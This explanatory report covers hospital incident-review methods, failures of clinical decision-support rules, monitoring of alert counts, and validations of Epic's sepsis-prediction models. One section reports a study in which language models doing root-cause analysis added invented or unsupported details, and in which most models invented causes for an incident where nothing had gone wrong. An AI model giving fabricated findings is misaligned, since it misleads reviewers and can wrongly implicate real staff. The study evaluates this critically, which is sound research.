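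### RCA2 and the strength of remedies

In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, published a reformed method of root-cause analysis called RCA2, or "RCA squared", in which the second A stands for actions. A hospital chooses incidents to review by how severe the harm could have been and how likely a repeat is, so a near miss can qualify. A team of four to six people starts work within 72 hours and finishes within 30 to 45 days. Staff who were involved give interviews but do not sit on the team, because they might find it hard to be objective.

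The team writes its findings as causal statements, which must give a preceding cause for every human error and every breach of procedure. "The doctor selected the wrong unit" would therefore be incomplete. An acceptable version might be "The order screen kept the unit from the previous order, which made it more likely that a doctor entering a total dose would order that amount per kilogram, and this led to an order for 38½ tablets."

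The team then chooses remedies using an action hierarchy, which the Department of Veterans Affairs developed from ideas in industrial safety. The hierarchy ranks actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing.

| Strength | Typical actions | What UCSF could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Remind nurses to question large doses; require a second nurse's signature |
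| Intermediate | Software changes, more staff, fewer distractions, checklists | Clear the unit after every order; give pharmacists a quieter room |
| Stronger | Physical changes, simpler processes, controls that block an error | Make the system refuse any dose above a set maximum |

Each review should produce at least one intermediate or stronger action, along with a way of measuring whether it worked.

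The nurse had checked the dose by scanning the bar code. If the UCSF reviewers had still concluded that she should have checked, they would probably have recommended measures from the top row of the table: more training, a reminder at the next staff meeting, perhaps a rule about phoning the pharmacy. A call to the pharmacy would have reached the people who had already approved the dose. A reminder might help the next nurse, but only if that nurse already had doubts, and its effect would fade as staff left.

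If the reviewers identify the unit setting as the cause, the obvious remedy is to make the doctor choose a unit every time. This protects patients whoever is on duty, but it would miss a misplaced decimal point, which could produce the same overdose in the correct unit. A maximum dose would catch both errors. The reviewers could also have asked for a limit on how many tablets the robot may pack for one dose without a call from a pharmacist.

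Stronger actions can also do harm, as a trial involving the same antibiotic showed. Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, randomly assigned clinicians to a system that almost completely blocked orders for the drug together with warfarin, a blood thinner that interacts dangerously with it. Clinicians using this system abandoned the combination in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the comparison group. But four patients had clinically important delays in treatment they needed, and the researchers stopped the trial early. A maximum dose at UCSF would likewise have needed a quick override for the occasional patient whose serious infection requires a high dose.

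### The London Protocol and England's framework

Under the London Protocol, which Charles Vincent and colleagues revised in 2024, reviewers put more effort into explaining an incident. They identify the problems in a patient's care, then look for contributing factors at several levels, from the patient to the national context. Vincent has long disliked the term "root cause". He regards an incident as a window on the whole system, and many of the weaknesses it reveals may matter more for future patients than for the one already harmed.

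At the patient level, reviewers of the overdose would find a boy with an unusual disease whose mother had prepared him to take many pills. Task and technology factors include the dose-unit setting and warnings that looked alike regardless of severity. Individual factors include the nurse's short time in the job, and team factors include her reluctance to question an order that two colleagues had approved. The working conditions were a crowded pharmacy and an unfamiliar ward. The organisation had chosen which warnings to switch on and had let the robot fill any order. Nationally, the federal government was spending $30 billion to move American medicine quickly from paper to computers.

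A list like this helps reviewers avoid too narrow a finding, but the factors on it differ greatly in importance. Without the retained unit, this order would not have come out as 38½ tablets. A quieter pharmacy might or might not have changed the pharmacist's response, and nobody can say whether a slower national programme would have led to better order screens. Wachter thinks the programme's spending was justified. Reviewers who list every factor without estimating its importance can leave managers with a dozen recommendations and no idea which to act on first.

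The 2024 edition also asks reviewers to involve patients and families, follow the patient's care over a longer period and examine what went well. At UCSF, the mother could have told reviewers about her remark to her son, which was not in any computer record. They would also have studied how staff recognised the overdose and kept the boy alive.

England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework addresses an earlier decision, whether to hold a full investigation. The previous rules tied investigations to the seriousness of the harm, and hospitals produced many similar reports under tight deadlines. Under the new framework, each organisation studies its own pattern of incidents, identifies the problems it expects to learn most from, and writes a plan that reserves full investigations for those. National rules still require full investigations for some events, including deaths that probably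 resulted from problems in care. Other incidents get a lighter response, such as a meeting in which the staff involved compare what they expected to happen with what happened.

An English hospital with the same overdose could therefore investigate it together with near misses of the same type if it had never looked at confusion over units. If it was already redesigning its order screen, it could pass the case to that project and skip a separate investigation. Under the framework, reviewers also describe an area for improvement first, such as "doctors can't easily see which unit applies", and then work with the doctors who use the screen to design and test a change. This should prevent reviewers from recommending whatever remedy occurs to them in the final meeting. However, a hospital with a poor plan could leave an important incident without a thorough review.

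### Do reviews prevent the next incident?

Research on the actions hospitals choose is discouraging. Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 reviews in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated only 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 reviews at one American academic medical centre. The most common type of solution was training, at 20%, followed by process changes and reinforcement of existing policy. Several types of incident recurred during the eight-year study after the centre had reviewed them.

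Recurrence alone doesn't prove that the reviews failed, because they might have made the incidents rarer. Few studies have measured incident rates before and after reviews. The literature review *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado and colleagues, 2020) found only two studies that could establish an improvement. Percarpio and Watts (2013) found more favourable evidence in a comparison of 139 American veterans' hospitals, where those that carried out very few reviews had higher rates of some complications after surgery. But this may be because well-run hospitals both do more reviews and operate more safely.

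A Swedish case shows that weak actions can help without fully solving a problem. *Patient misidentification and data integrity risks in ultrasound imaging* (Osei-Donkor, Hassoun and Jabin, 2026) describes a delivery ward where staff often scanned patients without a booking and typed in their details by hand. The ultrasound machine then wrote an examination number into the patient identity field, and the images got stuck in temporary storage. Some images ended up under the wrong patient's name. The machine gave no visible warning of incorrect data.

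The hospital first contacted the staff concerned, reminded them of the correct procedure and tried to raise awareness. The problem became less frequent but continued. The hospital's investigators then recommended blocking examinations without a valid booking and identity, adding clear warnings and holding unverified images in a separate area. They found no confirmed harm to patients. The case report gives no figures on how much the reminders reduced the problem, so it is only modest support for the action hierarchy.

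Training is an understandable choice for hospitals because a manager can arrange it within weeks, before the review's deadline, while a new order screen may depend on the software company. Wachter acknowledges that UCSF could not fix some things without the software company, but says the hospital had a great deal of control over how it used the system. Setting a maximum dose or changing a default may need only a decision by the hospital's own committee. Seegert reports that UCSF changed both the record system and its internal processes after the overdose.

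The best-known critique is *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017) by Peerally, Carr and colleagues. They share NHS England's objection to simple chains of cause and effect, and say the name itself encourages a search for a single cause. They also criticise reviews for treating each incident and each hospital separately. Staff and managers may steer a review towards findings that suit them, and hospitals often fail to check whether the resulting actions worked.

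Defenders can fairly answer that many of these faults lie in how hospitals carry out reviews. UCSF's own review found numerous faults in the system rather than one culprit, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), and Wachter told Perna that such incidents never have one cause and might have ten. RCA2 addresses the complaint about weak actions by requiring stronger ones and measuring them. The London Protocol and the English framework drop the idea of a root cause, as does CAST, an engineering method that treats accidents as failures to keep a process under control. These reforms are reasonable, but hospitals still have little direct evidence that any of them reduces the number of patients harmed.

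Pooling incidents addresses another of the complaints. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, analysed 120 serious events related to health information technology from 2010 to 2013. The Hospitalist reports that 80% involved workflow and communication, the way people interact with the software, or the design and data behind clinical content and decision support. Individual hospitals can pool cases too. *How not to waste a crisis*, a study of three hospitals, describes one that used its electronic prescribing system to find medication errors and near misses that had gone unnoticed. The system wasn't designed to produce such reports, so the hospital's computing staff had to extract the data themselves. To study the unit setting, UCSF could run a similar search for every order with an implausibly high dose per kilogram, including those that somebody caught in time. It would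 then have a base rate to compare with the rate after the change.

Wachter also warns against taking the systems view too far. He has visited hospitals where staff clean their hands only half as often as they should, despite dispensers every few feet, and managers still call this a system problem. In his view, some of these staff choose to ignore a reasonable rule and should be held accountable. The overdose is different because the nurse was trying to follow the hospital's procedure. The doctor and the pharmacist did dismiss correct warnings, but they were using a system that had given so many incorrect warnings that its users had come to expect them.

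### Language models as incident analysts

Reviews take a lot of staff time, so researchers have tested whether language models could do some of the analysis. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o3 and Grok 3, all since overtaken by newer models, on 19 published incidents from a confidential American reporting system for radiation treatment. They gave each model only the background and a description of what happened, and asked for a timeline, a diagram of causes and effects, causal statements, lessons and suggested actions.

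A national panel of experts had already analyzed each incident, and the researchers used the panel's analyses as the reference. Five medical physicists scored the models' answers without knowing which model had produced them, with two physicists scoring each case.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel's causes that the model found | 80% | 75% | 72% | 69% |
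| Share of the model's causes that physicists judged correct | 92% | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| Answers with invented or unsupported information | 11% | 32% | 29% | 61% |
| Overall score out of 5 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 3.76 |

The models did not differ significantly in how many of the panel's causes they found, but they did differ in how much they made up. The unsupported information was mostly minor, usually an explanatory detail that the report did not justify, and it rarely changed the suggested actions, though the researchers did not formally grade its severity. Invented details are a particular problem in a root-cause review because a sentence such as "the therapist was distracted" can become a finding about a real person.

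An automatic comparison of wording picked up only some of these differences. For similarity to the panel's root causes, o3 scored 0.61 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, where 1 is the closest match. On lessons and actions, o3 scored below all three other models. But the four models' scores for the whole text did not differ significantly, and GPT-4o had the highest, 0.83, although physicists found unsupported information in about a third of its answers. A hospital that tests a model on its own incidents therefore needs people to check the answers against the reports. The two physicists also disagreed at times, giving the same verdict on unsupported information 79% of the time but the same overall score only 43% of the time.

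In one case, a model was prompted for a root-cause analysis and correctly produced none, though it failed every measure the researchers had set. The experts reviewed the report again and confirmed that it described a routine alert during daily treatment, with no harm and no workflow failure. The other three models supplied causes for a problem that had not occurred. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, because a team convened to find root causes tends to find some.

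The study used few cases, all public, so the models may have been trained on them. Results on two private incidents were satisfactory, but there was no expert analysis to compare them with. The incident descriptions may also have contained strong hints about the causes, which would mean the models were partly summarising. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and insist that people verify every cause and action. They have since used the method to sort 254 of their own department's incidents into a searchable database. One unsupported detail matters less there than in a single investigation.

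According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some hospital quality leaders hope that AI will find patterns across large numbers of reports. Others fear that it will produce generalities when a report lacks detail, and that hospitals will use it in place of discussion among people who know the ward. IHI found little real-world evidence on either the benefits or the risks.

The UCSF overdose shows the problem with thin reports. A first report might have stated only that a nurse gave 38½ tablets after scanning the bar code. From that, a model or a person could reasonably suggest training or a second signature. With access to the order history, a model might detect that the dose unit had carried over from the previous order, and it could search for other patients with the same error much faster than a committee could. Someone would still have to ask the nurse why she didn't call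 anyone.

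## Decision-support rules that failed without anyone noticing

At UCSF, the warnings appeared and two people dismissed them. Decision support can also fail by producing nothing, which leaves no entry in the display log for a reviewer to question. A missing entry is hard to interpret because a working rule also produces nothing when a patient doesn't meet its conditions.

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. All four affected reminders in an outpatient record system that the hospital had built, so the researchers could read the source code and interview the developers. Two of the failures lasted more than two years.

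### Four malfunctions in Boston

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, commonly makes the thyroid underactive. A rule in the hospital's record system therefore reminded doctors about any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. In November 2009 the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still matched only code 40.

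The failure had no visible effect at first, because patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records and their doctors still got reminders. Patients who started the drug after the change had the new code, but would not have qualified for a reminder until they had taken it for a year. After that year, reminders dwindled as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it. In February 2013, the reminder failed to appear for several test patients while Wright was demonstrating the system. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

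The team then graphed how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared. They found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had abruptly become less frequent in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011, while the matching reminders for children aged one, three and four had kept working.

| Reminder | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
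| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed but the rule didn't | 3 years 3 months | 9,774 missing firings | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two stray conditions | 850 days | 176,708 missing firings | Graph of past firings |
| All reminders | Software upgrade contained an error | A few days | 859,182 extra firings | Many users complained at once |
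| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | Drug-classification service failed after a server restarted | 19 days | 69,592 extra firings | Users complained almost at once |

Wright and colleagues estimated these effects by fitting a trend to the periods when each reminder worked, adjusting for weekends. The totals count firings, not patients, and one reminder can fire several times in a single visit. The researchers did not establish how many patients missed a test or were harmed, and some doctors will have ordered the test without a reminder.

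The two failures that produced extra reminders were easy to notice. After the upgrade, a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear. Missing reminders are harder to notice because the doctor sees no error to report. In the amiodarone case, reminders for other patients were still arriving, so the system appeared to be working.

The lead reminder also shows how hard it can be to reconstruct a rule's history. Staff were supposed to document every edit in a separate database, but its last entry for this rule dated from 2006. The researchers found a little-known automatic log that pointed to edits at about the right times, but a fault in the logging software had lost their order and dates. They finally had old backup tapes restored and found two extra conditions in the rule, on the child's sex and smoking status. The conditions didn't specify which values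 should count, so they could never be true. Somebody had probably meant to edit a different rule, and somebody later removed the conditions, again without documenting it.

If a hospital had reviewed the case of a lead-poisoned two-year-old in 2012, the reviewers would have found the rule working and might have concluded that the doctor had ignored a reminder. To avoid this mistake, reviewers need the rule as it was worded on the day of the visit, along with the log of its output.

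The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 said malfunctions occurred at least once a year. The most common contributing factors were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 respondents. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the sites, while staff reviewing performance reports had found them at only six. No respondent was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The survey went to a professional mailing list, and people who had dealt with malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so 27 out of 29 is not a reliable national rate.

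### Counting alerts

Users rarely report a missing alert, so a hospital needs another way to notice one. The simplest is to count how often alerts fire. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, describes one case in which a hospital stopped receiving advice from an outside service that assessed orders for scans. No alerts appeared for four days, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring caught the failure because the count had fallen from more than 1,000 a day to zero.

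Partial failures are harder to separate from ordinary quiet days. Suppose a rule fires 20 times a day on average. If the firings are independent and the underlying rate is steady, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* firings is e⁻²⁰ × 20ᵏ / *k*!. The probabilities from zero to eight add up to about 0.002, so a healthy rule would fire eight or fewer times on about one day in 480. If a hospital had 500 such rules and set an alarm at that threshold for each, it would get about one false alarm a day.

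The hospital could instead set the alarm at five or fewer firings a day, which would cut false alarms to about one every four weeks but delay the detection of real faults. If a rule's firings fell by half to an average of ten a day, an alarm set at eight would typically go off within about three days, and one set at five would take about 15. Either would catch a complete stop on the first day.

Real alert counts don't follow the Poisson model exactly. Far fewer alerts fire at weekends, so a monitor has to compare Sundays with other Sundays. Repeat firings for the same patient cluster, so there are more very quiet and very busy days than the model predicts. Rules that seldom fire need a longer window, because a healthy rule that averages three firings a day will have none on one day in twenty. Three days in a row without a firing would be suspicious.

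In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) tried this kind of monitoring on five years of data from an Oregon hospital running Epic, a widely used commercial system. An expert looked at graphs of 226 rules and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. The researchers confirmed four as malfunctions that neither staff nor users had noticed, found innocent explanations for eight, and could not classify the other nine. One of the four was a flu-vaccine alert that staff switched off after each season and had forgotten to switch back on for two winters. Another covered a clinic department that no longer existed in the system.

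The researchers then tested control charts, which flag a count that falls far outside its usual range or stays on one side of the average for too long. The charts worked for only 154 of the rules, because the rest had no stable history. Among those 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 rules that the expert had picked, plus 44 that the expert considered normal. So 29% of the flags matched the expert's judgement, and most of the expert's suspicions were not confirmed as malfunctions. Staff would have spent much of their time investigating rules that were working properly. That may be tolerable in a retrospective review of a few hundred rules, but daily alarms could cause alert fatigue in the monitoring team.

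More sophisticated statistics may help. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* reports that all six statistical methods tested in an earlier comparison found the known malfunctions in four decision-support systems. But finding a known failure is easier than picking out an unknown one among hundreds of working rules.

Finding out why an alert's count changed can also require interviewing its users. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic. The count for one alert, about patients who lacked the right infection precautions, had risen sharply in April 2023. The technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it, but interviews with its users revealed that Mayo had ended universal masking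 for COVID-19 at about that time.

### Slow drift and rules that never worked

Alert counts would probably have been a poor way to detect the amiodarone failure. Over the whole period, the reminder fired about 20 times a day when it should have fired about 28, and the shortfall grew gradually. If a monitor compares each day with the previous few weeks, its baseline falls along with the alert count. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but alert volumes usually grow over time, so it would soon flag rules that are working correctly.

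Counts don't help with a rule that was wrong from its first day, because there is no normal period to compare against. Of the 68 malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected from 14 American sites, 37 had been present since launch. In 33 of the 68 cases the rule fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Failures to fire are probably more common than these figures suggest, because more than half the cases came from users' reports.

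Some rules keep firing at a steady rate but for the wrong patients. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues found many of these at Partners HealthCare, the Brigham's parent organisation, by reading what clinicians typed when they overrode an alert. One rule was meant to warn doctors if a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also fired when the laboratory had returned a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning damaged blood cells had spoiled the sample. After staff corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. An alert that recommends aspirin when a blood marker of heart damage is high would misfire similarly if the software converted "less than 0.01" into a very large number.

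The researchers reviewed all 120 rules with at least ten comments and classified 62 as broken. They counted a rule as broken if it had contradicted its stated logic even once in the sample, so many of the 62 may have worked most of the time. The number of comments was a poor guide to which rules were faulty, but their tone was a better one. When the researchers ranked rules by how often the comments contained irritated words and punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault or needed improvement. Partners now emails each day's comments to the staff who maintain the rules, with the irritated ones highlighted.

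However, clinicians can't comment on an alert that never appeared, so this method misses silent failures. To find those, a hospital could search its records separately for patients who meet a rule's conditions and check whether their doctors received the reminder. Such a search would have exposed the amiodarone fault in the second year if it had used the drug's name or both codes. It would also work for a rule that had never fired.

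### CAST and the Veterans Affairs rules

The wrong drug code explains why the amiodarone reminder stopped, but not why nobody noticed for more than three years. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is designed to answer the second question. It builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, acts on a process and needs feedback on whether the process is staying within safe limits. In this view, an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. In Boston, the new drug code was valid and the software applied the rule as written, but nobody had connected the people who changed codes with the people who maintained rules.

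Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Establish the loss, the hazard that led to it, the limit that should have prevented it, and the sequence of events.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and which feedback they receive.
3. For each controller, work out its responsibilities, its part in the loss and why it acted as it did.
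4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or poor coordination.
5. Draw up a programme of improvements.

Reviewers using CAST pay more attention than those following RCA2 or the London Protocol to the information each controller lacked.

In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues, including Leveson (2025), mapped such a structure for the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose hospitals are moving to an Oracle record system. They used a companion method called STPA, which looks for hazards before an accident, and relied largely on interviews with experts. Their map therefore shows how rules could fail rather than how a particular patient came to harm, but a reviewer could also use it after an incident.

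Suppose the VA's reminder to order thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone stopped working 14 months ago, and a patient who never had the test is now in hospital with severe thyroid failure. The loss is the patient's illness, and the hazard is that patients on a risky drug go unmonitored. The review would need to examine three controllers besides the patient's doctor.

| Controller | Responsibility | Why the fault could persist |
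|---|---|---|
| Clinical council, a group of specialists | Reviews requests for new rules | May not track which rules depend on which guidelines |
| Health IT team | Builds and repairs rules | Has three or four people for about 4,000 rules; learns of faults mainly from clinicians' reports |
| Software vendor | Supplies about a third of the rules | Doesn't reliably tell the VA about new versions |

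The VA's system already records much of the feedback that could have exposed the fault, including how often rules fire and how often clinicians override them, but no group is responsible for monitoring it. The IT team considers this outside its remit and has no time for it. The data would also need cleaning first. The overall override rate of about 90% includes alerts whose only button is "OK", because the system counts clicking that button as an override.

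After 30 days the detailed logs are gone, and only a simple record of pop-ups remains. Reviewers of the invented case would arrive more than a year too late to see how the rule behaved when it failed. If a reminder failed like the original one in Boston, with no visible effect for the first year, even a prompt investigation of the first missed patient would start after the detailed logs were gone.

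The rules also lack clinical owners responsible for checking whether they still match current guidelines, whether they work and whether they have side effects. Some specialties, such as pharmacy, have enthusiasts who do this informally, but many other groups wrongly assume that the IT team does it. The VA carefully records the reason for each rule when approving it, but doesn't link that record to the live rule. The IT team told the researchers that it had received no feedback from root-cause reviews, even about incidents that rules had directly caused. As a result, the staff who could repair a rule may never learn that it contributed to a patient's injury.

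Thomas and colleagues recommend giving every rule a formal owner, employing enough staff to monitor the rules, and sending the findings of root-cause reviews to the people who maintain them. These proposals fit the evidence from Boston and Oregon, where most faults arose from ordinary maintenance. However, they didn't measure how often VA rules fail or test whether ownership would reduce failures. They also misquote the Boston survey, saying that 93% of respondents had experienced a malfunction in the previous year, when that figure was for malfunctions at any time. An owner would be most useful with longer-lasting logs and automatic counts, since nobody can watch hundreds of rules by eye.

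### Learned models

An analyst can open a fixed rule, see that it matches only code 40, and test it on a made-up patient. A learned model derives its predictions from past patients' data and usually has no single line to correct. It can also fail without changing how many alerts it produces.

Walsh and colleagues apply CAST to a model that chose patients for a programme of extra care. Its developers had trained it on insurance claims to predict future costs, which they used as a substitute for medical need. Some groups of patients use fewer medical services than they need, so their costs understate how ill they are. The model gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, and fewer of them got the extra care.

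The programme automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile. About 3% of patients score above that threshold however badly the model ranks them, so the number of enrolments would have looked normal throughout. Researchers found the problem by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score. The model was predicting costs, as its developers had trained it to do, so testing the accuracy of those predictions could have missed the harm.

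In the CAST analysis, the developers knew too little about the medical and social context, the administrators approved a model whose workings they couldn't see, and doctors may have trusted the model or shared its bias. None of them got feedback on its decisions once it was in use. Walsh and colleagues suggest tracking the number of chronic conditions among enrolled patients and publishing anonymous results by group. They also question whether giving a doctor the final decision would have helped, since a doctor with the same bias would approve the same choices.

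Models that work well at first can also get worse later. A hypothetical model flags the 50 patients at highest risk out of 1,000 each day, and 20 of those 50 go on to deteriorate. An update then stops a laboratory result from reaching the model. It still flags 50 patients a day, but only eight of them deteriorate, so the share of correct warnings falls from 40% to 16%. A hospital could catch this by monitoring the data that enter the model, or by rerunning it on a fixed set of old cases after every update, since any change in those scores would come from the software.

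The hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes to detect a change in its patients or in how doctors treat them, because rerunning old cases won't reveal one. Those outcomes can take weeks to arrive. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm, because the patient may never deteriorate if the warning leads a doctor to act in time.

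## Sepsis alerts: missed patients, late responses and workload

Researchers have repeatedly compared the predictions of sepsis-warning models with patient outcomes. These models score every patient every few minutes, including patients nobody is worried about, so a hospital that keeps the scores can work out how often the model misses sepsis and how often it warns without cause. Reviewers investigating a single late treatment need to know those base rates and roughly how quickly staff usually respond.

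### What the first Epic model missed

Epic Systems, whose record system many American hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression that added up weighted items from a patient's record and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The software had calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers used test results, treatments and diagnosis codes to establish which patients developed sepsis and when, then examined the earlier scores. They excluded stays in which the software could have alerted staff, so the model was in effect in silent mode. A score of 6 or more counted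 as a warning.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 38,455 |
| Stays in which the model would have warned | 6,971 |
| Patients with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model missed | 1,709 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model flagged | 843 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one warning in eight was for a patient who had it. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged. The model might have helped the other 183, or one patient for every 38 stays with a warning. Staff recognised sepsis in many of the 1,709 patients the model missed, so clinicians missed fewer patients than that figure suggests.

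The table counts each stay once, but a score can cross the threshold repeatedly during a stay. Staff who re-examined the patient every time would have made 109 evaluations for each case of sepsis that began within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

Researchers often summarise a model's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, well below the company's own figure.

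Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also regarded the 183 patients as a success, since staff might otherwise have missed them.

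Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 1,709 patients. The AUC would not have changed, because it takes every threshold into account. Epic's argument about the 183 patients is stronger. Whether finding them justifies 6,971 warnings depends on how long a nurse needs to check each warning and whether the check would have led to earlier treatment. The study could not show the latter because nobody saw the warnings.

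Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that the company identified sepsis from billing codes alone. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

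### Scores that follow a doctor's suspicion

A sepsis score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. The original Epic model used antibiotics as one sign of risk, so prescribing them could raise the score. The model would then appear to have predicted the illness, although the doctor had learned nothing new from it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen.

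| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on the strictest test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

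Some of the decline occurs because any model has less information early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when the sepsis criteria were met. To separate this effect from reliance on clinicians' behaviour, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and relied mainly on vital signs, nursing scores and medical history. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of early data could therefore explain much of the decline, and reliance on clinicians' behaviour probably explains the rest. Orders are also an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. More than a third of the lactate orders came from a preset bundle, which a doctor may sometimes order without thinking of sepsis in particular.

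In a root-cause review, the same problem can make staff look more responsive to warnings than they were. Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures at 02:50, a warning appears at 03:00, and the doctor orders antibiotics at 03:10. In the display and audit logs, she appears to have responded to the warning in ten minutes. But she was already looking for an infection, and her own order may have triggered the warning. If she had dismissed the warning because she already suspected infection, the log would have shown an override even though she had not missed a step. Reviewers can guard against both errors by putting the first relevant order next to the first warning in the timeline.

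### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the original.

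The researchers compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained the new model. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. Measured against the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the new model's AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90. For patients it flagged correctly, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. The new model therefore depends much less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one did at Michigan.

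It still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 warnings for each case that began within 12 hours. The threshold varied from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient with a score of 20 would have triggered a warning at Michigan but not at Emory. A reviewer needs to know the score, the version and the local threshold on the day.

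Two of the study's exclusions also matter for incident reviews. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no usable score for them. A missing warning in such a case is a known limitation rather than a silent failure that alert counts can reveal. The researchers also counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually received cultures and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would therefore count as not having it, although incident reviewers would most want to find that patient.

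The results also depend on whether researchers count patients or warnings. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model in silent mode at three Boston-area hospitals, without retraining it. They first gave each patient a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who didn't develop sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false warnings for every correct one.

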